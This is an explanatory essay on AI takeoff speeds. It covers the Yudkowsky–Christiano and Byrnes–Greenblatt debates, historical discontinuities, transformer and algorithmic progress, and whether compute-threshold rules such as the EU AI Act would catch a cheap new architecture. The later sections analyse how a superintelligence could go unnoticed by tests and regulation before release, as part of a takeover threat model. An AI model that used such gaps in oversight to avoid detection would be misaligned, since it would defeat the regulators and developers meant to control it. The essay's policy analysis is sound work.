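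Hanson attributes the gap between apes and people to culture. Chimpanzees pass on a few habits, but culture brings only small benefits until a species can transmit enough of it, and language took humans past that point. He adds that people with low IQs also can't do leading scientific work, though nobody has shown that their brains have a different architecture. Whatever first set humans apart also made the number of people the land could support grow faster, but did not immediately increase it.

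Paul Christiano has since taken over the case for gradual progress, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the technology itself, so someone usually builds it first. He thought a slightly worse superintelligence would already transform the world, so he expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

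Christiano argues that in the ape comparison, evolution selected for offspring rather than usefulness, and technology was a side effect. Usefulness could therefore jump while reproductive success changed smoothly. AI companies do select for usefulness, so if general ability is valuable, they will build crude versions of it as soon as they can.

Yudkowsky replied that this explains why evolution took the route it did, but doesn't change the main finding, since a small change to an ape's brain did produce something far more general. He also denied that an early version with most of a technology's parts must have much of its effect. The first nuclear reactor was nearly complete an hour before it went critical, and no currency with most of Bitcoin's ideas had a tenth of its transactions a year earlier. Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticised Christiano's reading, but Ngo reported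 only a small shift towards expecting a very fast change.

The ape comparison is weak evidence either way on the question of architecture. Our brains are about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and Forethought describes the human brain as largely a scaled-up primate brain. If that is right, the comparison shows that abilities can jump when a species' brains grow and it starts to accumulate culture, with little change in the brain's basic design.

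### An exchange about the first working version

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research challenged Byrnes's argument in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He accepted that a very different kind of AI might appear but expected its first version to be much worse than the final one. Developers would run that version on enormous clusters, probably in combination with LLMs. He thought that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, someone would use a far larger machine to train a system that could automate much of AI research.

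Greenblatt added that even an architecture with a simple core can take a long time to develop. A 30-page guide could explain most of what matters in a modern LLM, but reaching that design took many years.

Greenblatt also questioned the comparison with Go. One run of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player at hour 15 to above the best human's level by hour 40. By then it had used less than three times as much compute as at hour 15. Greenblatt thought this made progress look misleadingly fast. He estimated that if developers tuned a separate system for each compute budget, going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times as much compute.

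Byrnes answered that adding imitation learning would hold the new algorithm back. A person who doesn't understand a remark asks what it means, whereas a system trained to imitate learns to make the same remark in the same situation. He therefore expected a combined system to be no better than an LLM until the new algorithm was nearly finished. He compared LLMs to the respectable Go programs that AlphaGo overtook with a different method.

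Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison implies a less sudden change than Byrnes describes. It suggests that LLMs would first take over a good deal of human work, and the new method would then overtake people within a year or two, using vast computing resources.

Another commenter argued that natural selection keeps only changes that help, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it appeared. If there were 20 such parts, engineers with half of them might have a weak or very expensive general AI for years. Byrnes replied that half a brain-like algorithm would not look impressive, because it would do nothing that LLMs couldn't already do. Someone else noted that engineers need not find the parts in the order that evolution did. If you copy a steam engine piece by piece, it may not run until you add the last piece.

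Byrnes is more convincing about attention. LLMs have raised the standard that a new design must meet before anyone outside its field notices it, so a promising algorithm could stay obscure for a long time. Greenblatt's point about compute is stronger, because first versions usually use more compute than they need. The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 ran on 48 of Google's AI chips, while AlphaGo Zero played better a year later on four.

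### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts searched the history of technology for discontinuities, which it defined as single advances worth more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. In 2020 it listed ten that were clearly worth more than a century. Some came from building something unusually big, such as the steamship *Great Eastern*. Others used a new principle, as the first nuclear weapons did. Those weapons were worth about 7,000 years of earlier progress in energy released per kilogram of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. It looked mainly at cases that people had suggested as likely jumps, so the list shows that large jumps happen but can't be used to estimate how often.

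AI improves so fast that it would be hard for a new architecture to count as a sudden jump. At the recent rate, compute grows by a factor of 1.3 million in ten years. Even the 352-fold lead over the LSTM that Gundlach and colleagues projected for the transformer at 2023 budgets equals only about four years of that growth. Byrnes's algorithm would come closer, at about eight years, if it needed 2 × 10^22 operations to do what takes an LLM 10^27.

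The transformer brought fairly gradual progress. In June 2017 its larger version scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation, about two points above the best earlier systems. Its designers had built it for translation, but the next year Mia Chen, Orhan Firat and colleagues at Google gave a recurrent network many of the transformer's training techniques, and that network outscored the transformer, 28.5 to 27.9.

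The transformer's larger successes came from training it on huge amounts of ordinary text. OpenAI released the first GPT in June 2018, and four months later Google's BERT beat it by 7.7 points on GLUE, a set of language tests. Both are transformers, so that gain came mostly from the training method and the model's size. Google put BERT into its search engine in October 2019. By the end of 2020, transformers were competitive in image recognition. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, more than five years after the original transformer paper.

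In their 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky and Christiano drew different lessons from transformers. Christiano thought the graphs of progress would not jump much if transformers were added to them, and that transformers had arrived before researchers were testing the tasks where they help most. Yudkowsky said a world-ending design could start in the same way, with no big gain on existing tasks but much faster improvement on some that few people cared about. The record supports Christiano on the speed of the change, but it also shows that standard tests can miss most of a new architecture's value in its first year.

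Christiano made a more specific forecast about Codex, OpenAI's coding model. He thought its revenue might start below $10 million a year and then double annually, which would bring it to less than $160 million by 2025. In November 2025, the coding tool Cursor alone passed $1 billion in annualized revenue. Revenue from AI coding tools grew much faster than he expected, but it did so through a long series of better models, nearly all of them transformers as far as outsiders know.

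A cheap copy of an old model gives another measure of how small gains add up. In 2019 OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2. A program called nanochat now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes suggests a possible breakdown:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Better training data | 8 |
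| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms, including architecture | 5 |
| Code that makes fuller use of the chips | 2.5 |

These factors are rough guesses, but they look more like Hanson's picture than Yudkowsky's. Byrnes instead infers that researchers quickly get close to the best version of a method, so progress after a new discovery would be fast. He bases this on his estimate that learning algorithms have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, excluding the transformer itself and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data. He admits that the analogy is not strong evidence. It also leaves out the years developers spent building data centres large enough to show what transformers could do.

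### What a new design has to overcome

A new architecture competes with one that thousands of engineers have spent nine years improving. Poor tuning can hide its advantage at first.

The software is a larger handicap. Byrnes guesses that, on fixed hardware, good engineering can make a hasty early implementation about 20 times as efficient. If so, a design that needed a tenth of the transformer's operations would still take twice as long to train as the transformer until someone rewrote its code. Existing chips would slow it further if it relied on steps that have to run in order or on irregular access to memory. A company can rewrite code within months, but a new chip takes years, so an architecture that suits existing chips could spread much faster than one that doesn't.

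Some designs also need a lot of compute before their advantage shows. Mixture of experts may be an example. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10^20. Both estimates rise with scale, and both are far above the twofold gain that Gundlach and colleagues assumed. An academic group limited to 10^18 operations might have dropped the idea.

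These obstacles make a jump from an unknown laboratory less likely, but they could make any jump that does come sharper. If a design's advantage grows with compute, and everyone overlooks the design for six years, the advantage will be larger when someone tries it with the compute available by then. Large companies could also adopt the design quickly, since they already own the chips.

Several well-known researchers have started companies because they think current methods are missing something. Yann LeCun, who helped develop convolutional networks, left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion to build models that predict how the world changes. Flapping Airplanes started in January 2026 with $180 million to find ways for AI to learn from far less data. Sara Hooker, who coined the term "hardware lottery", co-founded Adaption Labs in 2025 to make models that keep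 learning after release.

The money shows what experienced people believe and what investors will risk, but it isn't evidence that a better architecture exists. Some of these projects may not replace the transformer. LeCun's approach, for instance, mainly changes the training goal, and the versions his team published at Meta used transformers to process images and video.

### How much warning would tests give?

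If a new design has the same multiplier at every scale, a laboratory can measure it in small experiments months before a large training run. Outsiders would have less warning, since the laboratory might publish nothing until it released a product.

An architectural gain that grows with compute is easier to underestimate from small tests, but hard to miss for long. Forethought argues that even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM at today's compute budgets. Each increase in compute therefore reveals good designs that smaller tests missed. Regular tests at several sizes, including results from failed designs, would catch many of these early.

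Most such tests would fail in Byrnes's scenario. A system that learns by working things out might predict text badly and so have a higher loss than a transformer. It might also fail an exam in a subject that it could teach itself within days. Researchers would have to measure how quickly systems learn an unfamiliar task from little experience, including systems whose designs look unimpressive. Even a good test might not leave enough time to act on the result if the time from first promise to superintelligence were anywhere from a few days to two years.

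### Would rules based on training compute catch it?

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. A model trained with 2 × 10^22 operations would use one five-hundredth of the 10^25 threshold. It would also fall below 10^23, which the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose.

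The Act can still cover such a model, because the Commission can designate one based on its abilities or number of users, including after a warning from a panel of scientists, and can change the threshold as algorithms improve. But somebody has to notice the model first, and the Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. Byrnes expects superintelligence to arrive before its developers have released anything.

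A smaller improvement would cause less trouble. If a new architecture cut the compute needed for a given ability tenfold, the leading companies would probably use the saved compute to train more capable models, and their training runs would stay above the threshold. But the rule would no longer cover developers trailing them, who could reach last year's abilities with a tenth of the compute.

Estimates differ on how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls, even without a new architecture. A proposed international agreement to prevent superintelligence, which would cap training runs at 10^24 operations, assumes that it falls threefold a year. Forethought thinks such estimates are too high for a world with a cap, because many past gains appeared only as training runs grew. With compute held at 10^18 operations, it puts the halving time at about 13 months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic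 Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how quickly later models match an ability that someone has already reached, forecasts a larger fall of 20-fold over the next year, with a range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

| Assumed fall in compute per year | Time until an ability needs a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|
| 1.9-fold (Forethought, compute held constant) | 3.6 years |
| 3-fold (the proposed agreement) | 2.1 years |
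| 20-fold (MIRI's expectation) | 9 months |
| 60-fold (MIRI's headline figure) | 7 months |

A commenter on the LessWrong version of the 60× post objects that the result depends on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The commenter expects the estimate to fall back towards earlier ones if those models are excluded. A cap would then last for years, unless someone found an algorithm like the one Byrnes describes.

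Lowering the threshold far enough to catch that algorithm would hardly be practical. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated that 3 × 10^23 operations cost roughly $200,000. At that rate, 2 × 10^22 operations would cost about $13,000, which almost any university department and many individuals could afford.
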